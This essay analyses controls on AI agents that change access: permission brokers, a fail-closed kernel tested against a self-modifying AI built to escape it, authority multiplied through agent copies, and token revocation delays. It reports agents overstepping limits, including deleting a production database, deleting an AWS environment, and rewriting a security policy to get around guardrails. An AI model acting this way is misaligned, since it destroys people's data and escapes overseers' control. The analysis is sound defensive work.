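A broker has to know which permissions a task needs. Silverlock would have people write a template for each kind of task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small language model can work out the permissions from the task description.

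The design has three layers. The first sets a fixed limit on the permissions each department can have. A small model then predicts which permissions the task needs, and a few rules remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests. Noyan used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, training the model on 500 and testing it on the other 100. For comparison, Noyan gave the same job to Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, along with six examples.

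| Result on 100 test tasks | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given a permission they did not need | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Average risk weight of unneeded permissions | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Each of the 15 permissions has a risk weight of 3, 2 or 1, depending on how dangerous it is, and the weights total 31. With somewhat stricter thresholds, the small model and the department ceilings together removed 84.4% of that weight. The ceilings alone removed 27.9%.

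Most of the remaining 15.6% consists of permissions the tasks needed. Each task kept permissions weighing 4.85 on average, compared with 22.35 under the ceilings alone, and only 0.53 of the 4.85 was unnecessary. So computing permissions for each task removes nearly all the access that an agent doesn't need.

The percentage also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The combined system denied 23 of the 100 tasks a permission they needed. At that rate, if a company's agents ran 400 tasks a day, about 92 would fail or have to be passed to a person. Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks denied a needed permission, and a precision of at least 0.90 (roughly, nine in ten granted permissions are needed). No configuration met both.

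The rules against dangerous combinations had no effect while the small model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. With the model switched off, the rules reduced the weight of three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair and were blocked only because the department had both. Noyan concludes that software should enforce such rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

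All 600 tasks were harmless, so the 84.4% figure only measures how little an agent could misuse after receiving an honest task description. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can write part of the description may get the model to grant too much. The example permissions are also ordinary ones, such as reading email, and error rates could differ for tasks that grant roles or change firewalls.

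### Keeping the broker out of the agent's reach

Dobrin and Chmiel's *kernel* authorises actions without carrying them out, but their requirements apply equally to a broker. Either must run as a separate process that the agent can query but not modify, and must be the only route to any action that matters, so that the agent cannot bypass it.

The kernel must also fail closed. If it is unreachable, individual requests fail, and the agent itself stops acting and cannot restart. An agent that switched off the kernel would therefore disable itself. The agent also cannot ask the kernel to accept new kinds of request, because the developers fix the list of accepted kinds when they build the program.

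The last requirement covers a kernel that an attacker has already taken over. Every permitted action goes into a log that must be signed with a key the company keeps elsewhere, such as on a hardware device. A hijacked kernel could approve any action but could not produce a log that passes an outside check.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on a copy of a production system, against a self-modifying AI system they had built to escape. The AI system attempted 1,000 changes to its own software. The kernel allowed 296 harmless ones and refused all 704 that targeted the protected core. With the kill switch on, the kernel refused another 300, including 91 harmless ones.

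These results are good, but the designers ran the test themselves. They assumed that the attacker could not read the company's signing key or alter the settings of the service that stores the policy, and no outside team has yet attacked a live deployment. They also proved mathematically that the system fails closed, but at the level of the code the proof covers only one small function with twelve possible inputs. They rely on tests for the signing code, the log and the policy evaluation, and tests can miss problems. After they rewrote the kernel in another programming language, the first full comparison in production found nine differences in behaviour that an earlier, sampled test had missed.

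An agent that manages access poses a further problem, because its job is to change permissions and network rules, including those that protect the broker. A request to add a service account to a group may pass all eight of He and Yu's checks and still give the agent's own account lasting power over the firewall, after which the agent no longer needs the broker. He and Yu prove that an agent cannot make uncertified changes, but they assume that no agent holds a credential that lets it bypass the broker. The broker must therefore not make any change that would give an agent such a credential.

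The company should therefore bar the broker from changing its own role, its log, the rules that make AWS refuse everyone else, or any group that can control these. For other grants, the admission service should run Harrison and colleagues' test.

### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

Companies replace agents with newer versions and run several copies when there is a lot of work. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how both practices can multiply an agent's authority even if a broker checks every request.

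Suppose an agent may spend 100 units and produces two modified copies of itself. Each copy stays within the original permissions, so each passes an individual check, but together they can spend 200. Under the envelope that allowed an agent to isolate five laptops an hour, two copies could isolate ten. Restoring last week's version of an agent could also restore an allowance it has already spent. If a company activates a new version before disabling the old one, both can act in the meantime.

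Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger outside the agents' control. When an agent splits, its copies divide the remaining allowance, and the original loses its authority in the same step. A replacement takes over from the old version in a single step, so the two are never active together. A restored version counts as a new agent and does not regain any allowance that an earlier version spent. In one test, an agent used 90 of its 100 units, and the ledger limited its successor to the remaining 10.

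Zhu and Wang also wrote 32 cases to compare methods. A rule that limits each version separately classified 29 correctly, and the full ledger classified all 32. Because they designed both the cases and the ledger, the ledger's perfect score is less useful than knowing which cases the simpler rule missed. Those involved authority copied between siblings and authority inherited from an ancestor that had lost it. The guarantee depends on the broker seeing every action and knowing which agent is asking. The prototype doesn't verify the caller's identity, so a company would have to add that.

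### Paths around the broker

A broker governs only the requests that reach it. Many organisations still run agents on shared API keys, and an agent can bypass the broker with any such key that has administrative rights.

He and Yu propose that the platforms close those routes. On AWS, organisation-wide rules can block every identity except the broker's from making risky changes. On Kubernetes, a checking program can reject any change that lacks the broker's mark. Dobrin and Chmiel add a test that stops a deployment if an enforcement point is missing, and a background program that looks for actions that bypassed one. Silverlock proposes that the harness and the network fail independently, so that if a request exploits a fault in one, the other still checks it, and acknowledges that the guarantee covers only mediated actions.

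These replies are convincing for a single cloud account. Most large companies also have older directories, several cloud providers and dozens of rented applications. He and Yu concede that converting existing systems is complex and that consistent enforcement across clouds is difficult. A company can at least measure the problem by regularly attempting a harmless change with the agent's own credentials, since every success reveals a gap in enforcement.

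### Rules that are wrong or too coarse

He and Yu acknowledge that the broker will carry out a harmful proposal if the admission service certifies it. OpenAI gives an example of how reasonable rules can allow this. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The vendor and the amount are permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody has authorised the agent to do. A broker that checked only the vendor and the amount would make the payment.

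Finer rules help in some cases. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed permission for each tool call and checks where the call's sensitive details came from. The system refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in an untrusted document. On two benchmarks of planted instructions, no attack on an agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded. A service desk agent is harder to protect this way, because the contractor's name normally comes from a ticket, and the company has to decide whether to trust tickets.

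Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system also analyses a policy before use, looking for dangerous combinations and for rules that make legitimate work impossible. They concede that none of this can make up for a policy that permits too much or trusts the wrong source. Silverlock would have software propose changes to the rules based on experience, removing permissions that tasks never use and adding ones whose absence keeps causing failures. The policy's owner would decide on each change, and would have to look closely because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks like normal work.

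### Valid work refused

In He and Yu's simulated workload, the strictest drift setting refused 4.2% of requests. It counted any background change to the target as drift, even a new description or tag. A higher tolerance would let more of these requests through. The agent can also apply for a new certificate, which takes little effort when software handles admission.

Noyan's 23% is a bigger problem. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push staff towards tools with less oversight, and a manager kept waiting for access may well ask a friendly administrator to grant it by hand. OpenAI's answer is to tell operators which limit blocked the request and what evidence would justify an exception. Silverlock is stricter and doesn't let anyone add access to a running task, even with good reason. Extra access requires a new task with a new authorisation. This prevents a manipulated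 agent from persuading somebody to lift a restriction partway through a task, but it also means restarting work that may be nearly finished.

### One service with the power to change everything

A broker holds in one place the powers that a company has taken away from its agents. Anyone who takes over the broker can use all of those powers, and if the broker fails, no agent can make changes that require them.

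The designers can fairly reply to the first danger that something has to hold these powers, and a broker is easier to defend than an agent. The prototype by He and Yu has about 4,200 lines of code, follows fixed rules and doesn't take instructions from emails. Insiders are harder to defend against. Dobrin and Chmiel admit that their kernel would not stop someone from misusing the company's signing key, although outsiders could detect the misuse from the log. They plan to require several people to sign together, but so far have only a prototype of this.

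To guard against failure, He and Yu run three copies of the broker and keep a separate emergency procedure for people. Dobrin and Chmiel accept that failing closed will cause outages. These outages do the most harm when the agent's job is to contain attacks, because an intruder who disables the revocation service also stops the agent from blocking the intrusion. A company that depends on fast containment could let the broker apply a few temporary restrictions, such as isolating a staff laptop, without up-to-date revocation data.

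## What agents with such powers have done so far

Reviewers, envelopes and brokers all cost money and slow down legitimate work, so a company choosing between them needs some idea of how often agents make harmful changes and how bad the results are. Their supporters start from different guesses. People who want to review every change expect harmful ones to be common, or severe enough to justify the wait. Supporters of envelopes think harmful changes are rare for well-chosen actions, and worry more that an attacker will keep going while a request waits in a queue. Supporters of a broker don't need to know how common harmful changes are, because a single bad change to an administrators' group may be enough to justify one.

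### What companies report about themselves

In October 2026 Illumio, the segmentation company, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to Help Net Security, 70% said they had let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent carry out security investigations or alter live systems unchecked.

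The 70% figure could include companies that give AI very different powers. A company that lets an AI tool close duplicate alerts would count, and so would one that lets an agent hand out administrator roles. Darktrace, another security vendor, asked a narrower question about the teams that watch for attacks, so the two surveys can both be accurate. Only 14% of security professionals said AI there could take some remedial actions independently, while 70% required a person's approval.

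In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed visibility without having a full record of agents' actions. If an agent at one of those companies put a contractor in the wrong group, the company might never find out, and then it could not report the mistake in a survey.

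Delinea (2026), which sells access-control software, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 employees at companies with at least 500 staff in eight countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. Only 36% could always trace an access to sensitive data back to the person who had authorised it. I would trust these answers more than answers about incidents, since respondents can check whether a feature exists. However, an agent that keeps its access after a session may not use it.

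Respondents were also asked about problems they had noticed, and the totals differ widely between surveys. Delinea (2026) ran a further survey of finance leaders, 879 of whom use AI in critical business applications. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) covers a survey by the research firm EMA, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports another.

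| Survey | What counted as a problem | Share reporting one |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
| Delinea, IT and security leaders | An AI tool or agent reaching sensitive data beyond its task in the past year | 87% |
| Delinea, finance leaders | An AI-related issue in the past year, such as a wrong transaction or an untraceable action | 84% |
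| EMA | An agent acting beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An agent violating its scope | More than half |

Differences in wording explain part of the spread in the figures. Delinea's headline refers to organisations that "saw" such access, while Help Net Security describes leaders who "reported or suspected" it. In Illumio's survey, 35% had received an AI recommendation that would have created a security risk and 24% reported an unauthorised action, according to TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*. The 76% therefore includes bad recommendations that somebody rejected.

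Many of the problems did not involve agents that perform actions. In the finance survey, Delinea (2026) found that only 35% of organisations had deployed such agents. Since 84% of the 879 AI users reported an issue, more than half of those reports must have come from companies without them.

Even a perfectly worded survey of this kind would not give an error rate, because it counts companies with at least one problem. If each change goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a company's agents make *n* changes a year, the share of companies with at least one problem is

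1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A share of 76% is consistent with an error rate of about 1 in 70 changes if each company's agents make 100 changes a year, or about 1 in 90,000 if they make 350 a day. The first rate would justify reading every request, but the second probably would not.

The answers also depend on who responds. In a survey of 1,000 IT professionals by the security company Heimdal (2026), 29% of US executives considered AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the practitioners who manage it. All these vendors also sell remedies for the problems they ask about. Their surveys are decent evidence that many companies lack records and automatic removal of access, but they can't show how often agents cause harm or whether human administrators cause less.

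Few companies seem to have given agents the powers at issue here. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that agents could write to collaboration tools at 53% of organisations but to identity providers, the systems that manage accounts and logins, at only 8%. Estimates of how many companies have agentic AI in production differ. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026) gives 24% in late 2025, while a Cisco survey reported in eChannelNews' *Top Breaking News Items from the 2026 RSA Conference* (2026) gives 5% of major enterprises.

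### Cyera's collection of incidents

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) avoids some of these problems by collecting actual cases. Working for the data security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and developers' discussion threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, select relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases of damage by agents, 188 of them without an outside attacker.

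The number 188 is less solid than it looks. One passage defines it as cases without an attacker and another as cases that involved corporate production environments, which is a different thing. The categories add up to neither 188 nor 344:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed guardrails or escalated privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
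| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption, such as invented records | 23 |
| Financial loss | 19 |
| **Total** | **218** |

Of the 218 categorised cases, 59 (27%) involved permissions or controls, but nobody can work out the share of the 188. The category is also broad. In one example, a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved nearly the whole available balance, about 1,446 USDT, to another of the user's accounts. In another, Claude Code created a Google Cloud project with its own billing setup without the user's authorisation. Both examples come from complaints that users posted on GitHub, so they give only the users' side. Neither involves an agent granting a colleague a role or switching off a protection.

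Entries in public trackers can be even weaker evidence. For example, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. It describes a general trend in attacks and classifies that trend as an incident. A count of such entries reflects journalists' choice of topics at least as much as agents' behavior.

Halamish and Tokarev expect cases involving permissions to be heavily under-reported, and they are probably right. Mistaken grants of access are harder to notice than missing databases, and a company that finds such a grant can quietly reverse it. The 65 deletions therefore don't show that agents delete data more often than they loosen access.

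The collection has 27 cases from January to November 2025 and many more since a sharp rise that December. Companies were adopting coding agents at the same time, and more use would produce more cases even if each agent had become safer.

The most useful case in the collection happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, a coding agent working in the company's test environment ran into a credential problem, then sent a command to the live system that deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup. The company's founder described the incident publicly, which makes it better evidence than an anonymous post.

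### Amazon and the Kiro coding agent

The best-documented dispute concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS). *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), in the Financial Times, reported that one AWS system was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reported that the tool had the same permissions as human staff and made the changes without the usual approval.

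In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

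The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon disputes the cause and scale, but does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

If Kiro asks before acting, either somebody approved the deletion when they should have caught it, or somebody had turned the prompts off and nobody reviewed it. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, suits either case.

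Fortune (2026) describes a later case at Amazon, whose retail website had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour outage. It links the trouble to inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old internal wiki. In a follow-up, Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but no longer did by the time of the meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error whose effects its systems failed to contain.

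### The agent that rewrote a security policy

The story closest to this subject has the weakest evidence. At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, CrowdStrike chief executive George Kurtz described an agent that rewrote the security policy of the company using it. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company gave the agent its security policy and the agent promptly rewrote it to get around the guardrails. *AI Agent Rewrote Security Policy at Fortune 50 Company*, a web article of doubtful reliability, claims that the agent belonged to the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company, lacked a permission it needed to fix a problem, and removed the restriction itself.

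Neither version identifies the company or makes clear whether the "policy" was a document or a rule that the company's systems enforced, which is the most important technical question. If it was a document, the agent edited some text. If it was an enforced rule, somebody must have given the agent credentials that allowed it to change the rule. Conference Intel's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), an AI-written review of the talk, describes it as stories from customers, without technical analysis. Kurtz also has a commercial interest, because in September CrowdStrike (2026) launched a product for detecting and stopping misbehaving agents.

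According to ITPro's *'The threat landscape is moving so quickly'*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all confirmed in 2026 that agents in tests or research runs had crossed security boundaries without anyone asking them to.

### Permission, judgement and review

By calling the cause "user error," Amazon implies that either the person or the AI was at fault, but not both. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz*, similarly points out that stories of rogue agents often involve misconfiguration or human error. But a misconfigured role explains only why Kiro could delete the environment, not why deletion seemed a good way to fix the problem.

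It helps to ask three separate questions about each case. Did the agent have more permission than its task needed? Did it choose an action a competent administrator would have avoided? Did the action take effect before anyone with enough information had looked at it?

| Case | Excessive permission | Mistaken judgement | Missing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Yes, according to Amazon | Yes, if the Financial Times is right | Probably |
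| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | Not evident | Yes, in the advice | No, but a person followed the advice |
| Kurtz's account | Yes, if systems enforced the policy | Unclear | Probably |

The PocketOS case is good evidence for a broker. The agent was working on a test environment and didn't need a credential that could delete live data. Without one, its attempt to delete the data would have failed with an error message. Prior approval would probably have worked too, since few reviewers would agree to delete a production database. A stop button would not have worked, because nobody reacts to an unexpected command in nine seconds.

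The AWS case supports both review and narrower permissions. Halamish and Tokarev recommend the popular rule that an agent should never exceed its user's permissions, but this case shows that the rule is not enough. Kiro apparently stayed within the engineer's role, which was too broad. Setting a permission limit for each task, as in Silverlock's design, would have been a better fit.

The retail case counts against relying on human review. An engineer, not the agent, made the changes to the website, but the agent's advice still did harm. A broker would have helped only if it also governed the engineer's changes.

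Kurtz's story, if true, supports the principle, shared by all three views, that an agent should not edit the rules that bind it. It isn't evidence for any one view over the others.

None of these cases supports letting agents act alone, but that is to be expected because they are all failures. Successes, such as an agent isolating an infected laptop in time, don't usually lead to incident reports. Evidence for and against envelopes therefore has to come from measured trials, such as the cyber range trial in which false alarms were a major drawback of using agents.

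### What it would take to estimate a rate

To estimate how often agents make harmful access changes, a company would need to count all the changes they make, by type and authority level. It would also need to find the harmful ones without waiting for complaints. The practical way is to pick changes at random and compare each with what the requester was entitled to and what the resulting permissions allow.

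The samples have to be large. If an audit of 1,000 random changes finds no harmful ones, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At 350 changes a day, that could still mean about one harmful change a day. To rule out more than one a month with the same confidence, the audit would have to find no harmful changes in a sample of about 31,500.

Each incident report should record what the agent's credential allowed, what the task required, who asked for the change, who approved it and what the approver saw. An investigator could then tell excessive permission from bad judgement or missing review, which is not possible from the public accounts of the AWS case. Reports should also cover harmful requests that a reviewer or broker refused, because counting only completed changes understates how often agents propose bad ones.

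Many companies could not yet supply data on how often their agents make mistakes. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance. In it, 11% said their companies automatically blocked an agent that stepped outside its job, 38% said they waited for a person's approval and 24% said they only logged the event. Companies also have little reason to publish mistakes that nobody outside has noticed, so calculating an industry-wide rate would probably require confidential reporting to a body that sells no security products.

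The same body would also have to collect figures on human administrators. Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could have caused the same interruption if someone had used any other developer tool or worked by hand, and nobody can test that claim without knowing how often people with such roles delete the wrong thing.

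## Checks that do not know a permission was withdrawn

A reviewer, an action envelope and a broker all depend on a policy check that uses current permissions. Suppose the service desk agent starts adding people to the wrong groups, and at 11:00 a security analyst withdraws its right to edit Database Admins. If the check still treats that right as valid at 11:20, the agent can keep adding people to that group without anyone bypassing the check. The check is relying on *stale revocation evidence*, which is out-of-date information about withdrawn permissions.

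Companies have more reasons to withdraw permissions from an agent than from an employee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a change of model or prompt, a leaked credential and signs of planted instructions. An agent's permissions could therefore change several times a day, and after each withdrawal an outdated check could approve an action that is no longer allowed.

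### How a check falls behind

Many services check tokens without contacting the issuer. Microsoft's Entra writes the permissions and expiry time into an access token and signs it. The receiving service verifies the signature and reads the permissions and expiry time from the token. *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a signature and an expiry time show that a credential is genuine and unexpired, but not that it is still in force. Microsoft says that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to detect a deleted account unless Entra notifies it.

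An agent's own software can also keep using an old approval. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined LangChain and OpenHands, two toolkits for building agents. Once a person has confirmed an action, neither toolkit rereads the approval policy before running the action. Santos-Grueiro also found five published security advisories in which an approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it. In one of them, the agent OpenClaw ran a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy.

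Some services, including Exchange and SharePoint, work from copies of Conditional Access policies and group memberships. Microsoft warns that changes to either may not take effect for up to a day, though it has reduced the delay to two hours for some policy updates.

Even when no system deliberately keeps a copy of a permission, a large cloud provider needs time to spread a change across its servers. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* says that changes to users, roles and policies must travel between servers and regions and that caches can add to the delay, but it gives no maximum. For AWS's separate encryption key service, *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* says the delay is usually less than a few seconds but occasionally several minutes.

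An agent can also lose a permission between passing a check and making the change. For example, a request might pass at 10:59 and wait in a queue until 11:02, so the agent makes the change even though it lost permission at 11:00. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted, because only the service carrying out the request can stop it. When work is queued or delegated, the delay between check and change can last hours or days.

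### Removed on record only

The opposite error is a record that shows access as removed when it still works. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), published on the security firm ERNW's blog Insinuator, describes an administrator who disables a suspicious account and revokes its sessions. This stops the account from obtaining new access tokens, but one it already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes. If the log shows a revocation at 11:00, an investigator might wrongly rule out that account as the source of a change made at 11:40.

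OAuth's standard method of revoking a token has a similar gap. The revocation request goes to the issuer, so a service that never checks with the issuer can keep accepting the token. A record can also be accurate but too narrow. For example, the directory correctly showed that the contractor had left Helpdesk, but he still belonged to Database Admins.

A company should treat a withdrawal as complete only when the enforcement point refuses a request. To measure the delay, ERNW's testers withdrew access, then retried the old token every 10 seconds until the service rejected it. A company could do the same with a harmless request and log both the order to withdraw access and the first refusal. It would need to test each service separately, because a refusal from Exchange does not show that the firewall will refuse too.

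Records can also lag after access is restored. Microsoft says that if an administrator disables an account by mistake and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes. This delay makes it riskier to withdraw an agent's access on a weak suspicion, especially while the agent is helping to contain an attack.

### Counting the changes at risk

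The *exposure window* is the time during which changes can take effect without permission. It consists of the delay before the withdrawal reaches the check and the delay between the check and the change taking effect.

exposure window = delay in learning + delay from check to effect

changes at risk = changes per minute × exposure window in minutes

Suppose the agent makes two changes a minute using a token valid until noon, and the analyst withdraws its permission at 11:00. If each change takes effect immediately, the window is 60 minutes and 120 changes are at risk. If each change waits a minute in a queue after the check, changes keep taking effect until 12:01, and the number rises to 122. The two extra changes pass the check in the minute before the withdrawal and take effect after it.

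Suppose the check reads current permissions from the directory but stores each result for five minutes. If a permission is withdrawn at 11:00, in the worst case the check stored its last result just before then and uses it until 11:05. With pushed notices, the directory sends the withdrawal to the enforcement point without waiting for the next lookup.

| How the check learns | Delay in learning | Changes at risk, immediate effect | Changes at risk, one-minute queue |
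|---|---|---|---|
| Token expires at noon | 60 minutes | 120 | 122 |
| Five-minute cache | Up to 5 minutes | 10 | 12 |
| Pushed notice, slow | 15 minutes | 30 | 32 |
| Pushed notice, fast | 30 seconds | 1 | 3 |

The slow-notice case assumes the longest delay that Microsoft says customers might see, and it carries three times the risk of the cache. Once notices arrive quickly, the queue accounts for most of the risk. Delays can also add up before news of a withdrawal reaches the check. If the five-minute cache is filled from a copy of the directory that is ten minutes behind, that news may take 15 minutes to arrive.

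These numbers put an upper limit on the changes at risk, but not on the harm those changes could do. One of the 120 changes could give a second account the same right over Database Admins, and that account would keep the right after noon. The window may also have no fixed end. In Delinea's survey, 42% of organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access after a session, so their window may last until somebody remembers to remove the access.

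### Shorter tokens and fresh answers

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner. A five-minute token would reduce the 120 changes to at most 10. But the agent would have to renew it twelve times an hour instead of once, and a brief outage at the issuer would stop its work. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found they made services less reliable and more annoying to use "without eliminating risks". In its documentation for Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications, Microsoft says long-lived tokens make services more resilient partly because they are renewed less often.

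Another remedy is for the service to check with the issuer whether a token is still valid. The OAuth 2.0 standard for this is *token introspection*. According to Insinuator, Entra does not support it, and Microsoft's reason is that an extra round trip for every request would add too much overhead and would not scale.

That reason is convincing for millions of requests to read email but much less so for access changes, because a company that makes 400 of them a day would need only 400 extra lookups. It could let services check tokens locally for ordinary work and require a fresh answer before any grant or change to a security control. *Provable Authority* takes a similar approach by giving each piece of evidence a maximum age that depends partly on the risk of the transaction.

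If the issuer provides no way to check a token's current status, a broker could look up the agent's account and group memberships in the directory. It would have to make sure it wasn't reading an outdated copy. Whichever source the broker uses, the agent cannot make changes while that source is down.

### Pushed notices

Pushed notices avoid most of these questions. The OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile is a standard that lets an identity service and the services that rely on it notify each other of events such as a disabled account. In Microsoft's version, called continuous access evaluation, Entra notifies services such as Exchange when an administrator revokes a user's sessions, and those services then refuse the user's existing token even though it has not expired.

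ERNW measured the delay for four Microsoft services, three times for each kind of event. SharePoint and Teams usually refused the old token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to manage users, groups and policies, took from a few seconds to several minutes. Three measurements per kind of event are too few for reliable averages, but they show that a company should not count on the old token being refused within seconds.

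When a user moved outside the permitted network addresses, every service refused the token immediately. Each service can check the address against its own copy of the rule, so it does not have to wait for a notification. A change to the rule would still have to reach that copy.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Insinuator reports that only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the testers could read supported the notices. Neither Azure Resource Manager, through which administrators change cloud resources such as firewall rules, nor Key Vault, which stores secrets, showed any sign of support. The program requesting a token must also ask for one that responds to notices. An intruder with a stolen refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens, can ask for an ordinary one instead.

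The limits are tighter for agents with their own identities. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers only requests to Graph and excludes *managed identities*, whose credentials Azure manages for the customer. It also covers only three events: someone disables the identity, someone deletes it, or Microsoft's risk detection rates it as high risk. Because removing a single role is not one of these events, the analyst might have to disable the service desk agent entirely to stop it quickly, which would also stop the work it was doing properly.

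Because Microsoft relies on these notices, it lets some tokens last up to 28 hours. If no notice arrives, an agent making two changes a minute could make 3,360 changes before such a token expires, compared with 120 for a one-hour token. Only seven of the 33 services issued tokens that lasted this long in ERNW's tests. For user accounts, administrators can restore the usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often people must sign in.

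*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a different design, in which an agent's access token works only with proof that the agent holds a matching key. When the company revokes the agent's access, the authenticator destroys that key once it receives a notice. The agent then cannot produce new proofs, so even an unexpired token should stop working, including at services that never received the notice. The design still depends on the notice reaching the authenticator.

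### Heartbeats and limited budgets

When a service relies on pushed notices and receives none, it cannot tell whether nothing happened or the notice got lost. With a *heartbeat*, the agent's credential stays valid only while the issuer keeps renewing it, so the system refuses access when renewals stop. If the issuer renews the credential every 30 seconds and the system tolerates one missed renewal, the agent loses access within a minute. An agent that makes two changes a minute could therefore make up to two after its permission is withdrawn. Each agent needs 2,880 renewals a day, and if renewals are interrupted for more than a minute, every agent that uses the system stops.

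All these remedies limit time, so a faster agent can do more damage in the same window. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes a credential that is valid for a fixed number of operations. After using them up, the agent has to ask for a new credential, and the issuer refuses if someone has withdrawn the permission. In a simulation with an agent making 100 operations per time step, the methods allowed these numbers of operations after a withdrawal:

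| Method | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|
| Token lasting 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Check every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Pushed notice that takes 5 steps | 500 |
| Budget of 50 operations | 50 |

The results follow directly from multiplying speed by delay, so the simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic. The budget appears to offer much less benefit when agents are slower. In another of Parakhin's simulations, agents acted in about half of the time steps, and a budget of 60 allowed an average of 32 unauthorised operations, compared with 30 for a token lasting 120 steps.

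Most agents that change access are slow by these standards. At 400 changes a day, an agent would take three hours to use up a budget of 50. A budget is more useful as protection against a sudden burst. If a hijacked agent jumps to 100 changes a minute, a five-minute cache allows 500, while a budget of 10 allows only 10. Renewing after every ten operations adds one request for every ten changes, which is a small overhead. But a budget limits only the number of operations, and as Parakhin acknowledges, an attacker could choose the most damaging ones.

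### Google Zanzibar's consistency tokens

Google's permission system, Zanzibar, handles outdated copies differently. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes Zanzibar as a graph of relationships, such as who belongs to a group and which group owns a document. Google keeps copies of the graph around the world, and some are slightly older than others.

A *consistency token* specifies how recent Zanzibar's copy of the permissions must be. Suppose an administrator removes Bob from a folder, and a colleague then adds a confidential document to it. When the colleague saves the document, Zanzibar returns a token marking that moment, and the application stores the token with the document. If Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the token with the request. Zanzibar must then use a copy at least as recent as the token, which will include Bob's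 removal.

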